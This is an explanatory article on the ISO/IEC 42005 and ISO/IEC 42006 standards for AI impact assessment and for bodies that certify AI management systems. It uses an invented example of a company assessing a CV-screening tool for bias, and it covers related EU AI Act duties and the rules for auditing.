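# ISO/IEC 42005 and ISO/IEC 42006: AI impact assessment and the rules for bodies that certify AI management systems

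## What the two standards are and how they came about

ISO/IEC 42005 and ISO/IEC 42006 are international standards on artificial intelligence (AI). The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) jointly published both in 2025. ISO/IEC 42005 gives guidance on assessing how an AI system affects people and society. ISO/IEC 42006 sets requirements for the independent bodies that audit and certify other organisations' management of AI. Both depend on ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023.

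### ISO/IEC 42001 and the AI management system

ISO/IEC 42001 is a management system standard, which means it applies to how an organisation runs itself. ISO 9001, on quality, is the best-known standard of this kind. A screw factory with an ISO 9001 certificate has shown an auditor that it sets quality objectives, checks whether it meets them and corrects its faults, but the certificate does not cover the screws themselves.

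ISO/IEC 42001 applies the same idea to AI. It requires an AI management system (AIMS), meaning the policies, objectives and processes by which an organisation governs the AI it develops, provides or uses. ISO/IEC 42006 (ISO/IEC, 2025) defines an AIMS in a very similar way.

To conform to ISO/IEC 42001, an organisation has to decide which of its AI activities the system covers, set a policy and make named people responsible. It assesses the risks of its AI systems and their effects on people, and it chooses controls, which are specific measures against those risks. An annex to the standard lists controls to choose from, and the organisation records which ones it applies or excludes, and why, in a statement of applicability. It uses internal audits and management reviews to check whether all this works, and corrects what doesn't.

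The subject matter is broad. The introduction to ISO/IEC 42006 mentions risk, data protection, data quality, cyber security, ethics and the validation of algorithms. ISO/IEC 42001 covers organisations of any size that provide or use products or services with AI in them, according to its scope as reproduced by the German standards institute DIN. A start-up and a ministry therefore work from the same text, and much of what an auditor looks for depends on the objectives each organisation sets for itself.

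### Who checks whom

Suppose a company in Pune sells software that ranks job applicants, and a bank in London is considering buying it. The company has built an AI management system, but the bank can't inspect that system itself. The company therefore hires a certification body, an independent organisation that audits the system against ISO/IEC 42001 and issues a certificate if the system passes.

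The bank can still doubt the certification body, because the company pays it. An accreditation body, usually a national organisation, addresses this by checking whether certification bodies are competent and impartial. India has the National Accreditation Board for Certification Bodies (NABCB), Britain has the United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS), and the United States has the ANSI National Accreditation Board (ANAB).

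NABCB's *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026) is a form used for part of this check. The certification body lists its own documents and fills in one column of a checklist, and NABCB's assessors complete the rest. NABCB has added the requirements of ISO/IEC 42006 to the checklist in red. The form has date columns for a first and a second response, so NABCB evidently expects some exchange with the certification body before it is satisfied.

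The London bank may never have heard of NABCB. Accreditation bodies recognise each other's accreditations under an international arrangement to deal with cases like this. UKAS's *Celebrating the launch of Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated* gives the principle as "accredited once, accepted everywhere".

Until the end of 2025, two organisations were behind the arrangement, the International Accreditation Forum (IAF) and the International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation (ILAC). On 1 January 2026 a single body replaced them and launched its own Multilateral Recognition Arrangement, according to Global ACI's *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated launch unifies international accreditation organisations* (2026). The Hong Kong Accreditation Service's *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated Officially Launched* (2026) adds that the body had registered in New Zealand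 in December 2024 and that it takes over the role of IAF and ILAC. The short name, Global ACI, came in April 2026 with a new logo and website (Global ACI, 2026). Global ACI adds no extra layer above IAF and ILAC, so where an older document refers to IAF recognition, it means the role that Global ACI now fills.

Global ACI's arrangement concerns accreditation bodies, NABCB assesses the certification body, and the certification body assesses the company's management system, but none of them certifies that the software ranks applicants fairly.

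### Guidance for the organisation, requirements for the certifier

ISO/IEC 42001 requires a company to assess the impact of its AI systems, and ISO/IEC 42005 gives the company a way to do this, from timing and responsibilities to the written record. ISO/IEC 42005 defines an AI system impact assessment as a formal, documented process by which an organisation considers the impacts on individuals, groups and societies.

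The final draft from ISO/IEC (2025) relates this work to three other standards: ISO/IEC 38507 on the governance of AI, ISO/IEC 23894 on AI risk management, and ISO/IEC 42001. All three call for attention to the effects on people, and ISO/IEC 42005 is meant to explain how to consider those effects. It has separate annexes on its use with ISO/IEC 42001 and with ISO/IEC 23894.

ISO/IEC 42005 is guidance, so it uses "should" where a requirement would use "shall". For example, an organisation "should document the process for completing AI system impact assessments". An auditor can't record a failure against a recommendation like this, and no certification body can certify anyone against ISO/IEC 42005. A company may use its own impact assessment method and still conform to ISO/IEC 42001, provided the method meets that standard's requirements.

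ISO/IEC 42006 covers the bodies that certify AI management systems against ISO/IEC 42001, and it consists mostly of requirements. It adds to ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for bodies that certify management systems of any kind, and follows that standard's order clause by clause. Many clauses contain only a sentence stating that the corresponding part of ISO/IEC 17021-1 applies. Others add requirements. For example, certification bodies may not advise their ISO/IEC 42001 clients on management systems for AI, information security, data protection or risk management. There are also new rules on the competence of auditors and on how long an audit must take.

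These requirements take effect through accreditation. ISO and IEC cannot compel a certification body to follow them, and the published text states only that accreditation bodies can use the document as a set of criteria. NABCB has done so. BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42006* (2025) goes further and describes compliance as now necessary for work on ISO/IEC 42001. That is a fair description of accredited certification, but an unaccredited certifier can still sell certificates without any assessor checking it against ISO/IEC 42006.

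ISO/IEC 42006 also refers directly to ISO/IEC 42005. It requires the members of an audit team to have, between them, knowledge of impact assessment, and it lists ISO/IEC 42005 among the documents they should know in particular. Auditors may well base their idea of a good assessment on ISO/IEC 42005, even when the company they are auditing has never read it.

### The committee and its votes

Both standards come from Subcommittee 42 (SC 42), the AI subcommittee of JTC 1, which is the joint technical committee of ISO and IEC for information technology. According to its *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (2025), the subcommittee first met in Beijing from 18 to 20 April 2018 and created working group 1, on foundational standards, at that meeting. Working group 1 is responsible for ISO/IEC 42001 and both of the newer standards. By 2025 SC 42 had 49 voting members and 26 observers.

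The members are national standards bodies, and SC 42's chair, Wael William Diab, sums up the rule as "one country one vote". They vote more than once on the way to a standard:

- **Proposal.** National bodies vote on whether to start the project at all, usually over twelve weeks.
- **Draft international standard.** Experts in the working group write a text, and national bodies comment on it and vote.
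- **Final draft.** After revision, national bodies vote on formal approval, and publication follows if the vote succeeds.

ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *New Work Item Proposal (NP)* (2024) shows the first step in a later SC 42 project. In this form, the American member proposed a framework for schemes that assess AI systems. The proposal went out on 28 June 2024, and voting closed on 24 September. At its October meeting, SC 42 treated the project as approved and arranged to share the work with ISO's committee on conformity assessment.

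SC 42 can go ahead with work even when some members object. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *Resolutions taken during the 14th SC 42 Plenary* (2024) record that Australia, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States objected to a ballot on guidance about the quality of generative AI output. SC 42 requested the ballot anyway, and its business plan a year later lists the subject as a new area of work.

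Before a national body votes, it collects opinions in its own country. McGarr's *Pioneering new certification body engagement with ISO/IEC 42001* describes how BSI and UKAS did this in December 2022, while the draft of ISO/IEC 42001 was open for public comment. They held a series of activities with certification bodies, asked whether the standard would suit them and their customers, and passed the answers to BSI's AI committee. Consulting them was sensible, since a standard that nobody can audit is of little use for certification. It also let firms that expected to earn money from the standard comment on it, and BSI belongs to a group that sells certification.

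### From project to publication

ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023. Work had already begun on its two companion standards, ISO/IEC 42005 on impact assessment and ISO/IEC 42006 on certification bodies. DIN's *Information technology*, a project record, shows when work on ISO/IEC 42005 began and when its first public draft appeared. AI Standards Hub's *ISO/IEC 42006* gives the same dates for that standard. The later dates come from the catalogue entries for both projects and from the final drafts of ISO/IEC 42005 (2025) and ISO/IEC 42006 (2025).

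| Step | ISO/IEC 42005 | ISO/IEC 42006 |
|---|---|---|
| Start of project | 9 August 2022 | 27 January 2023 |
| Draft international standard | February 2024 | 25 October 2023 |
| Go-ahead for a final draft | 18 October 2024 | 17 October 2024 |
| Release of final draft | 5 February 2025 | 5 February 2025 |
| Final vote | 19 February to 16 April 2025 | 19 February to 16 April 2025 |
| Publication | 28 May 2025 | 7 July 2025 |

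The project editors were Peter Deussen for ISO/IEC 42005 and Susanne Kuch for ISO/IEC 42006, both from Germany. The final drafts date from late January 2025, a few days before their release.

The draft of ISO/IEC 42006, the rules for certifiers, was out two months before ISO/IEC 42001 appeared, which suggests that SC 42 meant the rules to follow it closely. The final version came out nineteen months after ISO/IEC 42001, about four months later than the due date of 28 February 2025 shown in the catalogue. Organisations could therefore seek certification for a year and a half before the specific rules for their auditors were published. ISO/IEC 42005 came out some ten weeks before its catalogue due date of 9 August 2025.

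### What changed between drafts

ISO and IEC also released marked-up copies that show the changes between drafts. The interesting change in ISO/IEC 42005 is from "actual and potential impacts", in an earlier contents list, to "actual and reasonably foreseeable impacts", in the final draft and the published standard. Almost anything is a potential impact, so the newer wording makes the task more manageable by limiting it to what an organisation could be expected to anticipate. It also leaves more room to argue afterwards that a harm was unforeseeable.

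In the marked-up copy of 42006 (ISO/IEC, 2025), a template for certificates moves from a normative (binding) annex to an informative (non-binding) one. Certification bodies can now lay out certificates as they like, though the main text still prescribes some of the contents. Judging by the page numbers, the worked examples of audit time grew from about one page to ten, which should help certifiers set similar audit times for similar clients.

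The list of standards on which ISO/IEC 42006 relies changed late. In January 2025 it gave no dates, which would have meant that the latest edition of each standard applied. The published list names particular editions, including the 2015 edition of ISO/IEC 17021-1 and the 2023 edition of ISO/IEC 42001, so a new edition of either won't automatically apply through ISO/IEC 42006.

The scope may also have become less strict. The catalogue entry for the 2023 draft from ISO/IEC (2023) ends with the statement that any body providing AIMS certification "shall" demonstrate the requirements. The published scope has no such sentence and describes the requirements, "when implemented", as supporting a body's claim to competence. But the marked-up copy contains the later wording and doesn't mark it as a change, so the catalogue entry could be an outdated summary.

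### Length and price

Neither full text is free. ISO/IEC 42005 has 39 pages and costs 181 Swiss francs, and is also sold together with ISO/IEC 42001 at a 10% discount (ISO/IEC, 2025). ISO/IEC 42006 has 31 pages and costs 159 francs (ISO/IEC, 2025). A buyer of ISO/IEC 42006 will also need ISO/IEC 17021-1, because a large part of ISO/IEC 42006 consists of references to rules in that standard.

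## Carrying out an AI system impact assessment with ISO/IEC 42005

ISO/IEC 42001 makes impact assessment compulsory. Clause 6.1.4 requires the organisation to set up an assessment process, and clause 8.4 requires it to carry out that process at planned intervals and when it proposes significant changes.

Sources differ on which systems this duty covers. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026), a comparison of ISO/IEC 42001 with American and European rules, limits it to systems with a high potential impact. *Co-designing an AI Impact Assessment Report Template* (Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues, 2024) mentions no such limit and includes effects on human rights, legal position and life opportunities. An organisation can satisfy both readings by giving every system a short assessment and those with a high potential impact a full one.

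A company in Pune with 30 employees sells software that ranks job applicants and passes or rejects each CV before a recruiter looks at it. The company and all its figures are invented, but the steps in its impact assessment follow ISO/IEC 42005.

### Preparing the assessment

Clause 5 of ISO/IEC 42005 covers the process and clause 6 covers the written record. BSI's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence (AI) — AI system impact assessment* (2025), the British edition of the published standard, has the same twelve headings in clause 5 as ISO's final draft.

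The clause begins with the factors that shape the process, both internal, such as policies, contracts and appetite for risk, and external, such as the law, local culture and competition. The organisation should document its process, keep the document up to date and make it available to interested parties "where appropriate". A few pages and a template may be enough for an organisation of 30 people.

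Under clause 5.3, the organisation should document how the assessment fits with its risk assessment and its other impact assessments, and how it will deal with the impacts it finds. The Pune company reuses its earlier study of how it handles applicants' personal data, and enters serious impacts in its risk register.

Clause 5.4 lets the organisation decide how often to assess, taking account of the law, its contracts and the level of risk. The guidance on reassessment is more specific, with triggers that include changes in the system's intended use, users, data or performance, in the law, or in the places and sectors where the organisation works. The organisation should reassess before making the change, which matters here because a later assessment can't help applicants whom the software has already rejected.

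The same clause lets an organisation reserve full assessments for "high-risk" systems, provided it documents what makes a system high-risk. It can use a shorter assessment to decide which systems qualify. The Pune company checks whether each system affects anyone's access to work, so its meeting scheduler needs only a one-page assessment, but the CV tool needs a full one.

The organisation next sets the scope of the assessment (clause 5.5), which can be a whole system or one component and should take account of the organisation's role in the supply chain. If several AI systems connect, the organisation should consider a single assessment for all of them. The CV tool contains one model that extracts text from CVs and another that scores it. The company assesses them together because an unusual page layout can cause errors in the extracted text and so lower the score.

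Under clause 5.6, the organisation assigns responsibility for the scope, resources, contact with interested parties, reporting and escalation. Those responsible need suitable experience and access to information. In a small firm, the developer who built the model is the obvious candidate but also has the most reason to overlook problems. The Pune company therefore puts its compliance manager in charge and has the developer supply the facts.

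### From thresholds to approval

Clause 5.7 covers thresholds for sensitive uses, which can have a significant adverse impact on people or societies, and restricted uses, which laws, contracts or the organisation's own policies constrain. The law firm CMS describes this and the later steps in its summary, *ISO/IEC 42005:2025*, although it often writes "must" and "required" where the standard only makes recommendations. CMS says organisations should base their thresholds on legal requirements, stakeholder expectations, ethical frameworks and the state of the art, and should document what happens when a use turns out to be sensitive or prohibited.

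The Pune company classifies CV screening as sensitive. Before testing, it decides that each group's pass rate must be at least 80% of that of the group with the highest pass rate. If any group falls below this threshold, only the managing director can approve release.

The company then assesses the tool (5.8) by running it on 5,000 past applications for engineering jobs. The tool passes 1,200 of 4,000 men (30%) and 210 of 1,000 women (21%).

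0.21 ÷ 0.30 = 0.70

To analyse the result (5.9), the compliance manager compares this ratio with the threshold and works out what it means for people. At equal pass rates, 300 women would pass, 90 more than now. With this many applications, chance is a very unlikely explanation. The ratio alone doesn't show why the gap exists or how many of the rejected women could have done the job.

The result goes to the managing director, who stops the release. The developer finds that the scoring model lowers applicants' scores for career breaks, and removes that factor. In a second test the tool passes 1,180 men (29.5%) and 250 women (25%), a ratio of 0.85. That is above the threshold, but 45 more women would pass at the men's rate. The managing director approves the release on condition that customers report pass rates every quarter and that recruiters read a sample of the rejected CVs.

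According to CMS, the remaining steps are to decide how to report the results inside and outside the organisation while protecting sensitive information (5.10), who signs off and when to seek outside validation (5.11), and how to monitor and review the assessment (5.12). The Pune company sends its customers a summary with both test results.

A year later, a public hospital in Germany wants the tool for nursing applications written in German. The users, data, sector, country and law all change, and any one of these changes would be a reason to reassess. The earlier tests used engineering applications in English, so they reveal little about how the tool will treat nurses. The company tests the tool on German applications before delivering it.

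### What to write down

Clause 6 sets out what goes in the record. The headings in this table follow the published contents list, and the right-hand column continues the invented example as it stood before the German order.

| Part of clause 6 | What it covers | The company's entry |
|---|---|---|
| 6.2 Scope | The boundaries of the assessment | Both models, from uploaded CV to pass or reject |
| 6.3 System | Description, capabilities, purpose, intended and unintended uses | Intended: choosing whom to interview. Unintended: choosing whom to dismiss |
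| 6.4 Data | The data and their quality | Past engineering applications, four-fifths from men |
| 6.5 Algorithms and models | What the organisation uses and how it developed it | A bought-in model for text, the company's own for scoring |
| 6.6 Deployment environment | Places, languages, complexity and constraints | India and Britain, English only |
| 6.7 Interested parties | People directly affected, and others | Applicants; recruiters and trade unions |
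| 6.8 Impacts | Benefits and harms, failures, reasonably foreseeable misuse | Faster replies; fewer women interviewed; unreadable CVs rejected; recruiters ignoring the rejected pile |
| 6.9 Measures | Responses to harms and benefits | No scoring of career breaks; recruiters sample rejected CVs |

Clause 6.8 takes up about a third of the standard's pages. CMS lists fairness, privacy, safety, explainability and environmental effects among the clause's subjects, and says the assessor should estimate how large and how likely each impact is.

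The recruiter entry is an example of reasonably foreseeable misuse. The company did not intend recruiters to ignore the rejected pile, but busy people will predictably do so. The definition in the final draft refers to the behaviour of intended users, so it may not cover an applicant who hides text in a CV to fool the model. A careful assessor would record this kind of manipulation anyway.

### Impact, risk and the annexes

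Annex B compares impact assessment with risk management under ISO/IEC 23894. According to *Why consider AI system impact assessments*, by the British trade association techUK, impact assessments identify foreseeable impacts, while risk assessments set strategies for mitigation. This overstates the difference a little, since clause 6.9 of ISO/IEC 42005 covers measures to address impacts. techUK also mentions that the comparison separates effects on society and individuals from effects on the organisation, which is a more useful distinction.

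For the Pune company, the organisational risk is a discrimination claim or a lost contract, whereas the impact is that 90 women miss the next stage of an application. If none of the women learns that software rejected her, the company's risk is small, but the impact on them does not change. A firm that looks only at its own risk can therefore miss serious harm. According to CMS's description of Annex B, the findings of an impact assessment feed into risk management, so an organisation needs both processes.

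The other annexes are more practical. Annex A maps the provisions of ISO/IEC 42001 to those of ISO/IEC 42005. Annex C contains a taxonomy of harms and benefits, which can remind an assessor of effects outside their own field. Annex D helps an organisation coordinate the assessment with existing ones, such as those for privacy, security, human rights and the environment. Annex E is a template of about seven pages and may be the easiest place for a small firm to start.

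### How assessments go wrong

Triage can exclude the systems that most need a full assessment. If the Pune company had defined high-risk systems as those that make final decisions, its CV tool would not have received a full assessment, because recruiters make the final decision on hiring. Yet recruiters may never see the applicants the tool rejects. ISO/IEC 42005 recommends writing down the definition of high-risk but doesn't supply one.

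The EU's AI Act gives providers similar discretion to decide that a system in a high-risk area is not high-risk. EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint paper by nine campaign groups, criticises this discretion and a recent cut in what providers must publish about it. Those providers must still enter the system in a public database, while ISO/IEC 42005 has no equivalent requirement.

Organisations can also leave the people affected out of an assessment. The final draft names research, marketing, security, legal staff and labour representatives among those who can contribute, but job applicants would come under "other relevant interested parties". CMS considers consulting affected people part of a good assessment. Without this consultation, an assessor may not know what to look for. A few conversations with women returning to work might have led the Pune company to the career-break problem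 before it ran any test.

*Impact Matters!* (Züger, State and Winter, 2026) presents an alternative to self-assessment, developed with non-governmental organisations (NGOs). Outside auditors conduct interviews to examine an AI project's governance, data and effects, and the ratings are meant for public debate. The auditors have less reason to protect the product, but they audit it after deployment, when some harm may already have happened.

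Leaving thresholds to the assessor also makes it possible to choose one that the system will pass. If the Pune company had waited for its test result and then chosen a minimum ratio of 0.70, the original tool would have passed. Even the company's threshold of 0.80 allows a gap. With 30% of the men passing, the tool would have met it if 240 women had passed, 60 fewer than at equal rates. *Global AI Governance Overview* (Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh, 2025) reviewed more than 40 regulatory documents, including ISO/IEC 42005, and found that risk assessment frameworks often have a detailed structure but too little operational guidance. Anyone checking an assessment should find out who set the threshold, when and why.

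ISO/IEC 42005 also doesn't require organisations to publish their assessments. Canada requires its federal institutions to publish an Algorithmic Impact Assessment and the findings of peer review before launching an automated decision system, according to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026). Publication lets outsiders challenge a weak assessment, though it doesn't make the assessment good. *Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems* (2023) examines a completed Canadian assessment of a tool that reads employee reviews. The assessment began with yes/no questions, such as whether the stakes were very high, and left no room to elaborate. *Bureaucratic Silences* (2026), a study of Canada's public register of AI systems, notes that how well such assessments work depends on institutional incentives and on how organisations carry them out.

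The Canadian form is also a good argument for flexibility. A fixed questionnaire makes answers easy to compare, but it can miss whatever is unusual about a system. ISO/IEC 42005 has to work for a 30-person firm and a ministry, and for a chatbot and a medical device. A longer, more rigid procedure might also lead many companies to ignore the guidance, since techUK reports that they struggle to tie impact assessments to a commercial need.

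This justifies letting companies choose the method and length of an assessment. It is a much weaker justification for private definitions of "high-risk" or for thresholds set after the results are known. A company can settle both in advance with almost no effort, and a customer can reasonably insist that it does.

### What studies of assessment methods found

By 2021 there were already 38 impact assessment methods, according to a review that Bogucka and colleagues cite, but few public evaluations of them. To design a better report template, Bogucka and colleagues worked through five versions with 14 AI practitioners and 6 compliance experts, drawing on the EU AI Act, ISO/IEC 42001 and the AI Risk Management Framework of the US standards agency NIST. The compliance experts complained that existing templates often missed effects on people other than direct users. The practitioners agreed that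 these effects mattered but found them hard to define.

The researchers then filled in the final template for an app that supports meetings. Eight practitioners and five compliance experts rated the resulting report as more complete and broader in scope than a report in a more conventional format. It scored highest on alignment with ISO/IEC 42001 and the NIST framework, and lowest on alignment with the EU AI Act.

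This is useful evidence about layout, but weaker evidence about whether a template helps people discover harms. The conventional report had mostly the same content in a different order, without the list of benefits, so the readers were largely judging presentation. Also, all eight practitioners worked for the company that had developed the app.

Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia (2026), in *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment*, studied more directly how teams discover impacts. They ran ten workshops with 54 participants, some with help from AI and some without. Some teams used a Futures Wheel, a diagram with an AI use in the middle and rings of consequences around it. Others used Empathy Mapping, in which a team picks an affected person and writes down what that person sees, hears, thinks and feels. A control condition used free brainstorming.

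AI help improved the assessments for a chatbot companion, but made little difference for a system that allocates kidneys to transplant patients. Govers and colleagues suggest that current AI may be of limited use where deep expertise matters. Participants relied on AI more to group impacts and choose measures later on than to come up with the first ideas. For a CV tool, this suggests getting ideas from recruiters and applicants first, then using AI to help sort them.

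A long report is of little use to an applicant who wants to know what a tool does. *Impact Assessment Card* (2025) tested a short card that presents the risks and benefits of a use of AI, and found that it helped both ordinary readers and people who knew impact assessments well. The Pune company could publish a card like this without revealing how its model works.

Studies of this kind may also overstate how well the tools work. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025; RAI stands for responsible AI) points out that motivated practitioners are more likely to volunteer, and that earlier studies did not control for motivation. An employee who has to complete an assessment by a deadline may get much less out of the same template. Neither Bogucka and colleagues nor Govers and colleagues followed a system into use to see whether the assessment had prevented any harm.

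### The legal duty in Article 27 of the EU AI Act

The German hospital will face a legal duty as well as the recommendations of ISO/IEC 42005. Article 27 of the AI Act requires some deployers (organisations that use an AI system) to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before they start using it. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) quotes the article's list of these deployers: public bodies, private providers of public services, and users of certain systems for assessing creditworthiness or insurance risk. Bogucka and colleagues summarise the assessment as covering the affected groups, the risks of harm, how those risks are managed, and human oversight. The deployer must also notify a market surveillance authority of the results and update the assessment when circumstances change.

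Article 27 therefore applies to fewer organisations than ISO/IEC 42005, but it is legally binding. It covers the hospital because the hospital is a public body. A private bank in the EU normally wouldn't need an assessment to use the same tool for hiring, but it would need one for software that rates its customers' creditworthiness. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) makes a related point about cloud contracts and model partnerships, which Article 27 doesn't automatically cover. It also argues that affected communities should have enough information to test whether safeguards work.

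As of December 2026, Article 27 does not yet bind anyone. A set of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus delayed the duties for this class of high-risk system from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, gives the same new date. Systems already on the EU market by then come under the rules only after a substantial modification, but those intended for public authorities have a separate deadline of 2 August 2030.

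The amendments also let a deployer refer to its data protection impact assessment instead of repeating the same material. Fazlioglu's *Rewriting the rules of AI* lists "greater allowances" for Article 27 assessments among the reforms. EDRi accepts the change where the two assessments overlap, but fears that deployers will use it to avoid the wider assessment. That would be a loss in the case of the CV tool, because a hospital could store every application securely while the tool's scoring still led it to reject women more often than men.

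ISO/IEC 42005 can help the hospital prepare, and Annex D deals with this kind of overlap between assessments. But following the standard doesn't fulfil the duty in Article 27. The Pune company's assessment can't replace the hospital's own either, because the company doesn't know how the hospital's recruiters work or who applies for jobs there.

The hospital has the opposite difficulty, because it can't see inside the model. One privacy professional interviewed for *The State of the Practice in Privacy Impact Assessments* (2026) described a "power imbalance" in which deployers must carry out the assessment but may be unable to fix a powerful provider's system. Another interviewee expected friction inside organisations, since assessing fundamental rights could intrude on another team's work. The hospital has the most influence over the company before signing the contract, so that is the time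 to ask for the full clause 6 record and for a say in what happens if the pass rates diverge again.

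## Auditing an AI management system under ISO/IEC 42006

Before it signs with the German hospital, the Pune company decides to seek certification against ISO/IEC 42001. Anyone who has been through an ISO 9001 audit would recognise most of the process, because the basic procedure comes from ISO/IEC 17021-1. ISO/IEC 42006 adds rules about the certification body's independence, the people it uses, the evidence they see and the time they spend. The April 2026 edition of NABCB's checklist lists the clauses of both standards together, so the additions are easy to identify.

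### Independence

ISO/IEC 17021-1 already bans certification bodies from management system consultancy and from carrying out internal audits for the clients they certify. ISO/IEC 42006 makes the ban more specific by naming AI, information security, data protection and risk. The Pune company's certifier can't act as its external data protection officer, even though a firm might regard that job as legal work. Nor can a certifier carry out a client's internal audit under another name, such as "inspection" or "assessment".

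The ban also covers suggesting specific solutions for the AI systems themselves. An auditor may tell the company that nobody checks pass rates after release, but may not suggest which monitoring software to buy. Certifiers can still teach public courses if they give only generic, publicly available information.

Readiness reviews come close to the limit of what a certifier may do for a client. Tamura (2025), in *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process*, describes the optional review at Schellman, the certification firm where she works, as a way to find gaps before the formal audit. ISO/IEC 42006 permits such a review only if its sole purpose is to establish the scope and the client's readiness, and the certifier can't use it to justify a shorter audit. A list of gaps probably meets that condition, but company-specific advice on closing them does not.

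ISO/IEC 17021-1 lets certification bodies outsource work under certain conditions. ISO/IEC 42006 forbids this for ISO/IEC 42001 certification, so a certifier without AI expertise can't sell an audit and pass it to a firm that has that expertise. It can still hire freelance auditors, because ISO/IEC 17021-1 doesn't treat contracts with individuals as outsourcing.

The rules on liability are also stricter. ISO/IEC 17021-1 requires a certifier to have adequate arrangements, such as insurance or reserves. ISO/IEC 42006 requires insurance or an alternative that covers personal injury, property damage and financial loss. The cover must be in proportion to the clients' turnover, but the standard sets no ratio or minimum sum. Turnover is only a rough guide to possible harm, since a 30-person firm can screen applicants for very large employers. A note adds that the clients' AI systems affect the certifier's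 exposure, but excludes product liability.

### Who may carry out the audit

ISO/IEC 17021-1 leaves certifiers to set most of their own criteria for auditors. ISO/IEC 42006 sets minimum criteria for each one:

- **Education:** professional education or training equivalent to university level.
- **Work:** four years in a full-time job in data protection or information technology (IT), "and at least one year related to AI systems".
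- **Training:** 24 hours, including AIMS audits and audit management.
- **Auditing:** ten audit days or three management system audits in the last five years, under a more experienced auditor. These must include at least one surveillance audit and one initial certification or recertification audit.

Auditors must also keep their knowledge of AI and auditing current. In the work experience requirement, it is unclear whether the year on AI can count as one of the four years in IT. The natural reading is that it can, so someone who has spent four years in IT, the last of them on AI systems, would qualify. A certifier can avoid the ambiguity by requiring five years in total.

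The audit experience can come entirely from other fields, such as quality or information security. An auditor may therefore arrive at the Pune company with a year of AI work but without ever having audited an AIMS, so the mix of people on the team matters.

| Every auditor must know | The team must know between them |
|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 and how an AIMS documents its work | All the controls in ISO/IEC 42001's annex |
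| Basic AI concepts and the AI life cycle | Risk management, impact assessment, data quality and bias |
| Roles and responsibilities in managing AI | Algorithms, data science and machine learning |
| The client's sector, its technology and its risks | Software development and the industry's good practice on trustworthy AI |

The team must also be able to trace signs of serious harm to people back to the part of the management system that failed. For example, if the CV tool started rejecting more women, the team should be able to identify the release test or the monitoring that missed it.

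Impact assessment, where ISO/IEC 42006 refers to ISO/IEC 42005, is in the right-hand column, so one audit team member who understands it is enough. This works only if the team leader assigns that person to review the impact assessments. If that person spends the day on supplier contracts, someone without that knowledge will review the assessment of the CV tool.

ISO/IEC 42006 requires the person who reviews the audit report to have the same knowledge of impact assessment, but not the person who reviews the application, picks the team and sets the audit time. The omission is strange because the second person has to judge how many of the client's systems are high-risk.

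### The temporary rule for team leaders

A team leader needs more experience than the other auditors. The leader must have taken an active part in every stage of at least three management system audits, under an AIMS auditor who has already conducted three ISO/IEC 42001 audits. Few people could have met that requirement for supervisors when ISO/IEC 42006 came out, in what BSI's *Requirements for bodies providing audit and certification of artificial intelligence management systems* (2025) calls "a new certification market".

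Under a temporary rule, three audits against ISO/IEC 27001, the information security standard, can replace the three ISO/IEC 42001 audits for up to two years after the year of publication. The Japanese edition counts the two years from 2026, so the rule can last until the end of 2027. It relaxes only the audit experience requirement, so leaders still need their year of work related to AI.

ISO/IEC 27001 is a sensible substitute, since its auditors are used to risk assessments and statements of applicability. But information security auditors mostly look for threats to the organisation and its data rather than to the people its systems affect. Until 2028, a client would benefit from asking how many ISO/IEC 42001 audits the audit team leader has done.

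### Scope, confidential material and remote audits

Under ISO/IEC 17021-1, the Pune company must state in its application the scope it wants, its sites, its outsourced processes and whether a consultant helped build the management system. ISO/IEC 42006 also requires the certifier to identify the company's role or roles, such as AI producer, provider or customer.

The certifier must then ensure that the scope includes all significant processes and risks relevant to the AI system, and that the statement of applicability reflects them. Each certified scope needs at least one such statement. The client's risk assessment must also cover any connections to services outside the scope, such as a shared database. The Pune company therefore can't ignore the model it bought to extract text from CVs just because another firm built it.

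ISO/IEC 17021-1 deals with confidentiality mainly by requiring certifiers to protect their clients' information, and ISO/IEC 42006 adds rules for when a client withholds information from the certifier. Before the audit, the certifier must ask the client which information, such as source code or raw data, its auditors won't be able to see. It then decides whether it can audit the AIMS adequately without that information. If it can't, the audit has to wait until the client arranges access. The certifier and client also agree on safeguards for whatever the auditors do see.

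None of this requires an auditor to read source code. The Pune company may not want to hand over 5,000 job applications, but it could rerun its pass-rate test while the auditor watches. A slide showing the percentages would be much weaker evidence, because the auditor couldn't tell how the company had produced them. Under ISO/IEC 42006, the certifier decides whether the evidence is enough, and it has to delay its own work if it insists on access.

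ISO/IEC 17021-1 already allowed certifiers to audit by electronic means. ISO/IEC 42006 requires them to analyse the risks first, considering the client's sector, the type of audit, the technology and the people involved. They must document their reasons and show any remote work in both the audit plan and the report. If they find an unacceptable risk to the audit's effectiveness, they can't use remote methods.

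### From stage 1 to the decision

ISO/IEC 17021-1 divides the initial audit into two stages. In stage 1, the auditors examine the design of the management system and whether the client is ready for stage 2. ISO/IEC 42006 specifies what they need to understand, including the risk assessment, the AI policy and the information security policy. They must write a report, and the certifier must review it and confirm that the stage 2 team is competent before the audit continues.

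Tamura says stage 1 takes one or two days and stage 2 follows four to twelve weeks later, with a maximum gap of six months. ISO/IEC 17021-1 sets no such limit and requires only that the certifier consider how long the client needs to resolve its problems.

In stage 2, the auditors check whether the organisation does what its documents describe. At the Pune company, they would ask for the test results of several releases and look for the managing director's approval wherever the pass-rate ratio was below 0.80. *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 Audit process*, a client note from the British certifier LRQA, also mentions functional testing of controls on a sample. LRQA warns that sampling can miss problems.

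The auditors record each nonconformity against a specific requirement, with the evidence, and are not allowed to suggest its cause or solution. LRQA classes a missing or failed element of the management system as major, and a weakness that hasn't significantly affected the system as minor. By that definition, having no impact assessment process would be major, while one overdue review of the meeting scheduler would probably be minor.

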